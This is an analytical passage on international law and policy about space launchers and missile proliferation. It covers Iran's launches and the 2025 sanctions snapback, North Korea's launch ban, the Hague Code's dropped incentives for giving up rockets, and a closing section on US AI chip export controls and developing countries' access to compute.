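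### Simorgh, Qased and Ghaem-100

Iran launched the Simorgh, a larger liquid-fuelled rocket, in July 2017. The United States, Britain, France and Germany wrote to the Security Council, saying the launch was inconsistent with resolution 2231. They argued, using the MTCR's range and payload threshold, that a Simorgh configured as a missile would be able to deliver a nuclear warhead. Iran replied that it had no nuclear weapons and had designed nothing to carry them, and that the resolution did not restrict its space programme. Russia sided with Iran and objected to using the MTCR threshold, which resolution 2231 does not mention.

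Both readings of "designed" have a problem. If any rocket large enough to lift a warhead meets the test, the word adds nothing to "capable", and the negotiators need not have inserted it. If the test is Iran's declared purpose, Iran can never fail it. A sensible middle course is to look at the rocket's engineering. Western governments had one good piece of evidence on this. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on documents describing Iranian work in 2002 and 2003 on fitting a nuclear payload into the nose of a Shahab-3. Iran called the documents forgeries. The Simorgh's first stage uses a cluster of Shahab-3-type engines.

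That evidence concerns a missile's warhead section, though, and the Simorgh has only the rocket stages in common with a missile. Iran probably had the better argument about this launch under the wording of resolution 2231. The four governments seem to have known that their case was limited, since they called the launch "inconsistent with" the resolution rather than a violation of it.

Other statements omitted the qualification. In October 2017, a delegate complained in the First Committee that Iran had tested more than 20 ballistic missiles "capable of carrying nuclear warheads" since the JCPOA took effect (United Nations, 2017). The delegate was using the Security Council's criterion from 2010, which by 2017 had changed to whether missiles were "designed" for that purpose.

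The Qased rocket complicated Iran's case when it put a small military satellite, Noor-1, into orbit on 22 April 2020. Lewis and Hinz (2020), in *Iran's Satellite and the IRGC Space Program*, thought the satellite less important than who had launched it and how. The Revolutionary Guards, who run Iran's long-range missiles, carried out the launch. The rocket's first stage came from a liquid-fuelled missile in the Shahab-3 family, and its second stage was a new solid-fuel design.

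The United States said the Qased launch defied resolution 2231. Iran's foreign minister answered that Iran had neither nuclear weapons nor missiles "designed" to carry them, and Russia again agreed with him. The legal position had changed little since the Simorgh. Military satellites are lawful in themselves, and the United States, Russia and China have many. But Iran had defended its launchers as part of a peaceful programme, and now a missile force was launching a reconnaissance satellite on a rocket with a missile's first stage. The Youth Group's description of the Iranian space programme as an "enabler" of missile development fits the Qased much better than the Simorgh.

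The Ghaem-100 uses solid fuel in all three stages. The Revolutionary Guards first tested it in November 2022 on a suborbital flight, while the Security Council's request on missiles was still in force. On 20 January 2024, three months after the request expired, the rocket put the Soraya satellite into an orbit about 750 km up.

Britain, France and Germany condemned the Soraya launch as they had earlier ones, although it was no longer restricted by any Security Council text. They objected because the Ghaem-100 used technology essential to long-range missiles. Iran replied that peaceful technological progress was its right. The three governments were concerned about the Revolutionary Guards having large solid-fuel motors, which is a reasonable concern and probably a better one than they had about the Simorgh.

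### The sanctions return in September 2025

Resolution 2231 included a mechanism, usually called snapback, for restoring the old sanctions. If a JCPOA participant notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the earlier resolutions would apply again unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so one government could bring the sanctions back. The MTCR members' "reverse consensus" rule at Ottawa had worked in much the same way.

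Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreement's limits since the United States left it in 2018, and had restricted inspections. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four. The sanctions and resolution 1929 came back into force on the night of 27 September.

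Iran, Russia and China say the notice was void. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by keeping missile sanctions that were due to end in 2023. They also argue that the Europeans skipped the JCPOA's procedure for settling disputes. This second argument has some basis in the text, since a complaining state is expected to describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust that procedure. The Europeans answer that they began the procedure in January 2020 and that it did not resolve the dispute.

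Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant to start snapback, which favours the Europeans. When the United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had left the agreement. That precedent is less of an obstacle for Britain, France and Germany because they never left. Their position on procedure therefore looks stronger than Iran's, although Iran has a fair complaint that it lost most of the agreement's benefits after the American withdrawal.

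For satellite launches, the two sides' accounts of the law are now about as far apart as they could be:

| | If the notice was valid | If the notice was void |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1929 | In force again since September 2025 | Ended in January 2016 |
| Resolution 2231 | Does not end the restored sanctions | Expired on 18 October 2025 |
| An Iranian launch using missile technology | Prohibited | Unrestricted by the Council |

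On the European account, Iran is worse off than at any time between 2016 and 2025, because it is now under a binding ban, where before it had faced only a request, which had already lapsed. The Security Council's permanent members disagree, so the Council is unlikely to settle the matter.

Iran has continued to plan satellite launches. *Iran to launch three satellites from Martyr Soleimani constellation by late March* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported in October that the first three of 24 communications satellites were due by the end of the Iranian year, in late March. Iran says the satellites are meant to improve coverage in remote areas. The constellation is named after Qassem Soleimani, a Revolutionary Guards general whom the United States killed in 2020, and the name does not help Iran's claim that its space programme is purely civilian. The head of the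 Iranian Space Agency also expected to open a launch site at Chabahar, on the south-east coast, within months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data*. In one version of the headline, the newspaper described the space programme as seeking "better missile launchers".

Press TV's *World Space Week* (2026) presents the programme as an independent achievement under sanctions, and lists "security satellites" alongside Earth observation and communications. However, Russian rockets launched several Iranian satellites in 2025, including three that December, after the sanctions had returned. Iran can therefore get satellites into orbit without its own launcher as long as Russia is willing, but after decades of sanctions its government may not want to depend on Russia.

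### North Korea's stricter ban

The Security Council left North Korea less room than Iran to argue that satellite launches were allowed. Its first sanctions resolution on North Korea, in 2006, demanded that the country launch no more ballistic missiles. When North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009 and called it a satellite launch, some governments doubted that the resolution applied. Two months later, after a North Korean nuclear test, the Council settled the question with resolution 1874, which prohibits "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Unlike the wording for Iran, this ban applies whether or not a missile could carry a nuclear weapon. In 2016 the Council also barred technical cooperation with North Korea on such launches, "even if characterized as a satellite launch".

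In 2000, North Korea offered to give up long-range missiles if other countries launched its satellites. It defends its own launches as a sovereign right under space law. It joined the Outer Space Treaty in March 2009, a month before its disputed April launch, and warned shipping and aviation authorities in advance. It put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, and in November 2023 it orbited what it described as a military reconnaissance satellite.

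The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties. A Council ban therefore overrides the right to use space under the Outer Space Treaty. Iran's claim of a sovereign right fails for the same reason if resolution 1929 is in force, but it did not fail on this ground while the Council was only calling upon Iran to refrain.

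### How much depends on the nuclear record

These bans are the peaceful-use objection's best evidence that governments can treat a launcher as a missile in law. The phrase "ballistic missile technology" has no exception for civilian rockets, and launchers and missiles have so much in common that it would cover almost any launcher in the world. The ban applied to North Korea's launches even when it gave notice of them and they carried satellites.

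But the Council has used the phrase against only two states, each time in response to a nuclear programme. On 22 January 2013 it condemned North Korea's launch of the previous month, but it did not object eight days later when South Korea put a satellite into orbit on a rocket with a Russian first stage. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons by then, while South Korea was a member of the NPT in good standing.

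The Security Council left India free to launch satellites even after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In resolution 1172, it called on both states to stop developing ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. The resolution did not mention launches using missile technology, although India had already used a stage from its satellite launcher in the Agni missile. India launched more satellites the next year.

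A country's nuclear record therefore only partly explains whether the UN Security Council restricts its launches. Israel is outside the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, but the Council has never restricted its launches. The permanent members can veto any restriction on themselves or their partners. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has faced a ban that India and Israel have not. It has a fair complaint about unequal treatment, even if its uranium enrichment and its dealings with inspectors gave the Council good reason to act.

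The risk seems remote for Brazil, which belongs to the NPT, has no ballistic missiles and accepts inspections of its nuclear sites. No state with that record has faced a Security Council ban on its launches. The bans would also exist without the Code. Iran's experience should worry a government that wants to keep a space launcher while leaving a nuclear dispute unresolved, particularly if it has no ally with a veto on the Council.

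## The reward offered for giving up rockets, and why it was removed

Van Diepen (2022), in *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct*, recalls that incentives for renouncing ballistic missiles were prominent in the early discussions among the MTCR members who began drafting the Code in 1999. He was then an office director at the US State Department and oversaw its policy on missile proliferation. The adopted Code has one vague line on incentives. Earlier drafts went further, but they attached a condition that any state wanting to keep a launcher would find hard to accept.

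### From "incentives" to "may wish to consider"

The Helsinki draft of October 2000 had a one-sentence section headed "Incentives". Subscribing states would consider giving incentives, voluntarily and case by case, to other subscribers that ended their missile "and/or" launcher programmes and promised not to restart them. The drafters did not say what the incentives would be. MTCR members asked for media silence about the draft, but Disarmament Diplomacy's *Preventing Missile Proliferation* (2001) printed it in full that May.

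At Ottawa in September 2001 the members renamed the incentives "co-operative measures". *The Global Control System and the International Code of Conduct* (Fedorov 2002) quotes the new wording, under which subscribers would "resolve to consider engaging" in such measures with states that chose to "eliminate their existing Ballistic Missile and/or Space Launch Vehicle programs, as appropriate". Two added sentences left each arrangement to the states requesting cooperation and those "willing and able to provide it". Smith concluded that these additions separated the reward from the Code, since subscribing might be a condition for getting help but the Code itself would not provide any.

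France deleted the whole section before the Madrid meeting of June 2002. Only the line in the preamble survives in the adopted text, and Smith found it so insipid that he saw little point in keeping it.

| Text | What a state had to give up | What other subscribers undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki draft, October 2000 | Missile "and/or" launcher programmes, for good | To consider unspecified incentives |
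| Ottawa draft, September 2001 | The same | To consider "co-operative measures", arranged between the states concerned |
| Madrid version, June 2002 | Section deleted | Section deleted |
| Adopted Code, November 2002 | Nothing | Nothing, though they "may wish to consider" cooperation |

The words "and/or" and "as appropriate" left open what a state would have to give up. A country with both kinds of rocket might have qualified by scrapping its missiles and keeping its launcher, or a supplier might have insisted that it scrap both. Each supplier decided case by case whether to help, so in practice suppliers would have decided what was appropriate. Brazil could not have offered to scrap its missiles and keep its launcher, because it had ended its military missile work in 1995 and had only its satellite launcher left to give up.

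The deletion therefore removed an unattractive condition along with the reward. Smith thought the deletion made the Code less appealing to the states that the Paris and Madrid meetings were supposed to win over. That is probably true of governments that wanted any promise of help they could get. But India and Brazil were defending their launchers, so they lost little when the drafters withdrew an offer that might have required giving them up. They did lose a place in the text where they could have argued for better terms. Ahlström observes that most arms control agreements restrict the military use of a technology and make its peaceful use easier. After the deletion, the Code did very little to make peaceful use easier.

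### Cheap launches on other countries' rockets

The reward most often mentioned was a discount on satellite launches. Ahlström gives subsidised launch services as an example of what the drafters meant by cooperation. Smith describes a version in which states with launchers would form international consortia and offer favourable launch rates to countries that agreed not to develop launchers of their own. He thought the idea was becoming more practical in 2002, because the launch market had more capacity than customers.

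The great advantage of a launch service for suppliers is that they keep control of the rocket. The customer delivers a satellite to the launch site and has it put into orbit, without acquiring an engine, a drawing or any practice in separating stages. This avoids the drafters' difficulty in distinguishing launcher technology from missile technology.

In *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation*, Graham and Mistry (2006) later suggested a size for such a scheme. Existing space agencies would give a consortium five to eight launches a year for the civilian satellites of states that had renounced rocket programmes. Those states could still build satellites, and would also get weather, resource and communications data on competitive terms. By their count, the world's main launching states and agencies carried out roughly 290 launches from 2000 to 2004, or about 58 a year. The scheme would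 have taken around a tenth of them. This was affordable, but Graham and Mistry did not say who would pay for it.

Smith also mentions graduated incentives, under which a state would get more access to restricted technology as it accepted stronger verification. India would surely have preferred this, since it would have earned access by being open about its launchers rather than scrapping them. But the scheme would have required suppliers to relax the MTCR's controls, which the drafters were determined to protect.

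### Why nobody fought for the section

Ahlström reports that delegations in Paris severely criticised the section as weak and ambiguous. Some wanted a firmer commitment to cooperation in return for giving up missiles and launchers. Iran, India and Pakistan were reportedly disappointed that the drafters offered nothing more concrete. But non-members also disliked the idea of "buying out" rocket programmes, because launchers have civilian uses. Offering to reward a country for giving up satellite launchers implies that it should not be building them.

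The drafters could not easily have reworded the offer to meet both complaints. A list of discounts and quantities would have fixed the vagueness, but it would also have specified what states would get for ending civilian programmes. They could have offered the reward for giving up missiles alone and let states keep their launchers. That would have satisfied India's principle, but its armed forces would presumably still have objected, and the change would have alarmed the governments that thought a launcher was nearly a missile. Wagner reports in *States Meet to Discuss Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct* that participants in Paris already disagreed over whether MTCR members should offer launch technology to states that joined.

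The United States disliked any trade of missiles for rockets. *International code of conduct against ballistic missile proliferation* (Harris, 2002) reports that Richard Speier, a former Pentagon official, compared it to "offering peaceful nuclear explosions" to countries so that they would not develop nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty actually contains such an offer, though Speier evidently meant the comparison to sound absurd. Article V promises members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost. Because the treaty also forbids handing over the devices, the nuclear powers would have had to carry out the explosions themselves. Similarly, a country that provides a launch service puts another country's satellite into orbit without handing over the rocket. Speier's comparison is therefore a good argument against giving a country rocket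 stages, but a poor one against launching its satellites for it.

According to Van Diepen, the drafters toned down the incentives partly because they feared that a government with a worrying missile programme would join the Code to obtain support for that programme or to make it look legitimate. They had also seen other governments try to weaken or abolish export controls during the negotiations on chemical and biological weapons. A section on cooperation would presumably have given such governments a text to quote whenever an MTCR member refused a sale.

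By the spring of 2002, many MTCR members saw the section as a risk, and many non-members saw it as worthless or insulting. Russia was an exception. After the Paris meeting, its delegates said they were satisfied with the talks, but they wanted more detailed wording on technological cooperation and on guarantees for countries that gave up missiles. At the launching conference, Ireland supported technical cooperation as a way to bring in the states that had stayed away.

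### A bargain with invented numbers

A state offered cheap launches in exchange for its launcher should accept only if:

launch subsidy + political gain > value of its own launcher + cost of transparency

The following figures are invented. A country wants to put ten satellites into orbit over ten years. Foreign companies charge $60 million a launch, or $600 million in all. Finishing the country's own launcher and flying it ten times would cost $800 million. That is $200 million more, but the government would pay $250 million for protection against a foreign company or government refusing to launch for it. The launcher is therefore worth a net $50 million to the government.

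If the country gives up the launcher, it must spend $100 million on inspections to confirm that the work has stopped. In return it gets better relations with the supplier states, which it values at $100 million, and half-price launches, which save it $300 million. The table also includes two other countries with the same satellites and the same costs. One also wants a rocket industry, which it values at $800 million. The other wants the option of building long-range missiles, which it values at $1,500 million.

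| $ million over ten years | Wants satellites only | Also wants an industry | Also wants a military option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of own launcher | 50 | 850 | 1,550 |
| Launcher plus cost of transparency | 150 | 950 | 1,650 |
| Half-price launches plus political gain | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Free launches plus political gain | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Decision | Accepts at half price | Refuses even free launches | Refuses even free launches |

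More generous launch terms cannot make up the shortfall for the two countries that refuse. The subsidy is worth at most $600 million, when all ten launches are free, because a country with ten satellites has no use for an eleventh launch. Even then, the country that wants an industry would need a political gain of more than $350 million to accept, and the country that wants a military option would need more than $1,050 million. Suppliers could offer something other than launch services, such as contracts for satellite parts to replace the lost factory work, or protection against the neighbour that the missiles were meant to deter.

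The example also shows why the vagueness mattered. The deal is worth taking for the country that wants only satellites if the subsidy is worth more than $50 million. If suppliers promise only to consider a discount, the country has to multiply the $300 million by its estimate of the chance of getting it. It should refuse if it puts that chance below one in six.

A government that distrusts its suppliers will also value its own launcher more. A supplier can cancel a discount in a day, but a country that has dismissed its rocket engineers may need ten years to replace them. If the government valued protection against refusal at more than $500 million instead of $250 million, it would turn down the half-price offer even though it wanted only satellites. India had good reason to value that protection highly, because it had seen Russia cut back a signed contract for rocket engines under American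 pressure.

Real governments do not measure such values on a single scale, and the military option is particularly hard to quantify. But the subsidy would be limited whatever the numbers, and so would the appeal of the drafters' most concrete idea. India and Brazil both wanted an industry, and India also had a military programme.

### Russia's larger offer

Russia had already proposed a package that addressed more of these motives. President Yeltsin put forward the Global Control System at the Group of Eight summit in Cologne in June 1999. It would have operated under the United Nations, with launch notices, an international centre for launch data and a forum for consultations. States that renounced missiles for delivering weapons of mass destruction would also have received security assurances and help with peaceful space programmes. Rice (2000), in *Russia Proposes Global Regime On Missile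 Proliferation*, notes that Russia modelled the space assistance on Article IV of the NPT, which promises help with civilian nuclear energy.

Russia asked states to give up their missiles but let them keep their launchers. A country could have scrapped its missiles and received help with its space programme, which is much closer to what India and Brazil said they wanted. But this approach largely left unaddressed the concern of the Code's drafters that states could use launchers to conceal missile work. Fedorov observes that the Global Control System had no special focus on this problem.

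American officials focused on this in January 2000, in documents that leaked that April. They warned that a state could readily apply space assistance to its missiles. They also objected to offering every country the same incentives when deals could be tailored to each one, and they called the security assurances "unfeasible".

Doubts about the security assurances were probably justified. Russian officials proposed that the Security Council act under the UN Charter if someone attacked or threatened a participating state with missiles, but the Council could already do that, and any permanent member could still veto it. They also suggested that states with missiles promise not to use them against states without. Smith thought such a promise would have symbolic but little practical value, since the United States and its allies were unlikely to attack anyone with ballistic missiles. Iran had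 more reason to worry about cruise missiles and aircraft. Even Fedorov, who worked at a Moscow policy institute, doubted that anyone could guarantee the security of states that halted their missile programmes.

The Russian plan's offer of space assistance was not much more definite than the Code's. Harris describes the plan as having "defined incentives", but Pikayev (2001), in *Global Control System*, found no specific proposals for these incentives. Pikayev himself suggested discounted launches, an idea also circulating among MTCR members. Russian officials told the first Moscow meeting that participants should work out the details together.

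The Global Control System attracted governments that the Code's drafters struggled to reach. Representatives of 46 countries came to Moscow in March 2000, and the United States sent an observer who took no part. More than 70 countries attended the second meeting in February 2001, including China, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea later turned down invitations to the meetings on the Code in both Paris and Madrid. The United States was the only MTCR member not to attend the second Moscow meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Holds Second GCS Conference*.

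American opposition was the main reason the plan lapsed. Russia had promoted it as an alternative to the national missile defence that the United States intended to build, which gave Washington a strong reason to distrust it. In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, so the plan could no longer serve its original purpose. The plan had also become unwieldy. Pikayev complained that by 2001 it covered almost everything in missile non-proliferation, including the MTCR and the Code, which got in the way of more specific measures.

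The two governments had agreed in July 2000 to merge their ideas into one mechanism, but the Code's drafters kept the launch notices and left out the assurances and the space assistance. Ahlström reports that Russian representatives still mentioned the Global Control System in 2002 but that nobody took steps to advance it. Russia subscribed to the Code in November 2002.

### Argentina and South Africa

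Two countries had given up rockets before anyone drafted a reward for doing so. Argentina ended its Condor ballistic missile programme in 1990, along with plans to export its production technology to Egypt and Iraq. Van Diepen attributes this partly to the MTCR, which had cut off Western technology. He spent much of his career on such controls and may overrate them, but they would have made the missile take longer and cost more to finish. In the terms of the invented bargain, suppliers lowered the value of Argentina's rocket instead of offering a reward for giving it up.

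Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993, and from 1996 the United States launched several Argentine scientific satellites in joint projects with NASA. This is roughly the kind of reward the drafters later had in mind. It got Argentina's satellites into orbit without a launcher of its own, but Argentina still could not get launcher technology, and it has since gone back to developing a satellite launcher, the Tronador. Launches on American rockets evidently did not permanently satisfy its wish for an industry.

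South Africa promised in 1993 not to develop long-range missiles, and by 1995 it had eliminated the main components and infrastructure of its launcher programme. Van Diepen puts "space launch vehicle" in inverted commas when he describes that programme, which began under apartheid. South Africa had already dismantled its nuclear weapons, so a long-range rocket had lost most of its military value. It was also coming out of international isolation, so it had an unusually large amount to gain politically from giving up the programme. It joined the MTCR in 1995, and in 1999 an American rocket launched a small satellite built at Stellenbosch University.

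States do sometimes give up rockets, but in both of these cases political change at home or abroad had already made giving them up more attractive, and launches came later as a modest extra. Pikayev offers Britain as another precedent, because it dropped its national missile programmes in the early 1960s and concentrated on satellites. But Britain is a poor model for India or Iran, because it bought Polaris missiles from the United States and so still had long-range missiles after it gave up making them.

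Read literally, the Helsinki and Ottawa drafts would have given Argentina and South Africa nothing, because the reward was for ending "existing" programmes and both countries had already ended theirs. Such a reward favours states that kept their programmes. It might also encourage a government to start a rocket programme just to be rewarded for ending it. The drafters could have avoided this by rewarding every state without rockets, but that would have meant subsidising launches for most of the world.

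### North Korea's offer in 2000

North Korea came closest to explicitly trading its rockets for satellite launches. It had stopped flight-testing long-range missiles in 1999, and in 2000 it offered to curb its missile programme if other countries launched its satellites. Accounts of the terms differ. Pikayev, writing a few months later, describes a freeze on the missile programme in exchange for three satellite launches from a foreign site. Graham and Mistry say that Washington offered two to four launches a year if North Korea renounced long-range rockets. The accounts also differ on what North Korea would have given up, since a freeze would have let it keep the missiles it had.

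The talks stalled in 2001, after a new American administration took office, and nobody found out whether North Korea would have kept to such a deal. Launches were only part of what it wanted. Pikayev reports that it had hinted at abandoning its missiles and missile exports in return for, among other things, full diplomatic recognition by the United States. That is consistent with a military motive, since a state with such a motive would need mostly political gains to make giving up missiles worthwhile. It also supports the American view that separate deals suit such cases better than a standard reward, since only the United States could grant that recognition.

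The offer could also be used to test what North Korea wanted. The country had described its 1998 rocket launch over Japan as an attempt to orbit a satellite. If it wanted only to put satellites in orbit, free launches would have met that need, and a refusal would have been hard to explain.

The test is less informative for other countries, because a state that wants a civilian rocket industry would also refuse. Brazil, which has no ballistic missiles, would probably have turned down cheap launches. Iran has kept developing its own launchers while Russian rockets carry its satellites, but military aims are only one possible reason. A supplier that treated every refusal as proof of a missile programme would repeat the mistake that India and Brazil complained about.

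## Developing states' claims to beneficial AI when chips are restricted

Developing countries now make a claim about artificial intelligence that resembles India's and Brazil's peaceful-use objection. They fear that controls aimed at a few rivals will also keep a useful civilian technology from them. The controls restrict compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute denial means restricting a state's access to advanced AI chips, or to remote use of them. It only partly explains why poorer countries lack compute, because many could not afford the chips anyway.

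### Why governments control chips

An AI developer needs data, engineers, methods and compute. Governments can do little to stop methods from spreading, since researchers publish them, engineers change jobs, and anyone who has a model's file can copy it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them running together for weeks, so a buyer who smuggles in a few dozen gains little. Very few companies can make these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features.

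This short supply chain gives the United States unusual reach. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American licence if certain American technology went into making it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded its chip controls since October 2022 to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can get for military and civilian purposes. If so, the effect on Chinese civilian AI is intended.

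### What the American rules cover

American rules count chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers:

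| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Britain | Few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland | Licences, within a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | General refusal |

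Each buyer in the second tier could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year outside the cap, and companies that met strict security conditions could have far more. Every developing country was in the second or third tier, but the second also included rich countries such as Poland and Switzerland.

BIS announced in May 2025, under the Trump administration, that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners, but it formally rescinded most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, when a new interim rule took effect. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored its earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries: those under an American arms embargo, those that raise national security concerns, and those that raise concerns about missile technology. Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are in the missile group, so American worries about their missiles now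 affect whether they can buy AI chips.

BIS also added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. No licence is needed if the final recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without the licence a Brazilian competitor would need.

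The third main change concerns remote use. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of importing one. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its B200s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

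The arms-embargoed group also includes very poor countries such as Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. The remote-access limit is unlikely to affect them, because hardly any company there could rent hundreds of advanced chips at once. India, Kenya, Nigeria and most other developing countries are in none of the listed groups, and the rules of late 2026 are much looser for them than the Diffusion Rule would have been. Brazil and the four South-East Asian states face stricter rules than any the United States had previously enforced.

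### How much of the shortage is denial

AI computing power is very unevenly distributed. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, but the distribution would still be very uneven unless the estimate greatly understated other countries' share. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

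Neither figure explains why the other countries have so little. A restriction only holds a country back if it could otherwise have obtained the chips. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country 50,000 H100s over three years. At about $30,000 each, they would have cost $1.5 billion. Running them would have taken about 70 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Brazil or Indonesia might have wanted more chips than that, but Nepal, which faces no cap today, would have run out of money long before it reached the limit.

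Developing countries mostly describe the problem this way themselves. In January, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, called the lack of connectivity, skills and expertise "a fundamental challenge" (Group of 77, 2026). At a UN session that July, Nepal's ambassador named connectivity, affordability and digital literacy alongside computing resources, according to the automatic transcript, *Bridging AI divides* (United Nations, 2026). El Salvador's vice-president recalled that pupils in mountain villages played solitaire on their new laptops because they could not get online. A speaker from a Philippine training programme said the programme had trained more than 400,000 people, but that local governments often had no budget to employ them.

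Export controls would not have changed any of this. They may even help buyers in unrestricted countries a little, since restricting sales to Chinese companies leaves more chips for everyone else. But they could also hurt some buyers indirectly. Singapore and Malaysia are natural places for neighbours to rent compute, and if licensing slows data centre growth there, a start-up in Dhaka may have fewer nearby suppliers and pay more.

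Apart from the embargoed countries, being denied chips matters most for those rich enough to build large data centres but not trusted enough to buy chips freely. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and several Gulf states are in this position. They are a minority of developing countries, but they include some of the governments best able to build their own AI industries.

### What governments have agreed on paper

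The most direct UN text on access is the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as resolution 78/311. China proposed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Assembly emphasised that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, and called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

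A government could cite that last phrase against chip controls, which discriminate between buyers. China, as the main target of those controls, had an obvious interest in the wording, but Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, presented the resolution as a matter of fairness to others. China could have had both motives. Fu said that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024).

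But the resolution gives a buyer very little to enforce. It is not binding, and it does not mention chips, computing power or export controls. States are to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves a supplier free to refuse, as similar wording did in the 1996 declaration on space. The Assembly also limited the resolution to "the non-military domain". That made it easier to adopt, but it avoids the main difficulty that the same chip has both civilian and military uses.

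In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. The Compact included a commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the Dialogue's UN website. The Dialogue's set subjects include capacity-building, access to AI applications, skills in high-performance computing, and open models, but not access to chips.

The summit that India hosted in February 2026 went no further. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, but its initiatives were voluntary, and critics called it too generic to protect the public (Dawn, *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, 2026). The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, credited India with drawing attention to the need to "democratise AI resources", but complained that too many forums were working on overlapping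 agendas (*Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, 2026).

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping spoke at the city's annual AI conference a year later. The prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the president of Kazakhstan attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A Chinese-led organisation could offer Chinese models and training, but it could not authorise exports of chips that the United States controls.

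### What developing states ask for

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). In the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies and academics, put safety first (Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*).

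The most detailed joint list of requests dates from two months earlier. On 8 May Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), said developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies" and called for better access to "data, computing resources, foundational models, and digital public goods". It also wanted technology transfer on "fair and equitable terms". This is a stronger demand than the "mutually agreed terms" of resolution 78/311, because terms can be mutually agreed and still be unfair.

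The group was surprisingly mild on export controls. Uruguay said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined", but it did not name any measure or country or call for any repeal. A bloc of more than 130 states has to find wording that all of them can accept, and some members would rather keep on good terms with Washington. At the Dialogue itself, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for permanent capacity-building programmes, voluntary finance, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN, and did not raise restrictions on technology flows.

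Individual governments differed more than the bloc's statements suggest. The table shows what five of them asked for or described in the session on AI divides, and whether buyers in those countries generally need an American licence for advanced chips under the November rule.

| Government | What it wanted or described | Licence generally needed |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Its own capacity to build and govern AI, to avoid dependency | No |
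| Bangladesh | Compute on concessional terms for the least developed countries; small open models; seats on standard-setting bodies | No |
| Brazil | More autonomy in selected areas, several suppliers, technology transfer on favourable conditions | Yes |
| El Salvador | Foreign companies' AI services in public schools and a national telemedicine service | No |
| Nepal | Local expertise, stronger institutions and open standards | No |

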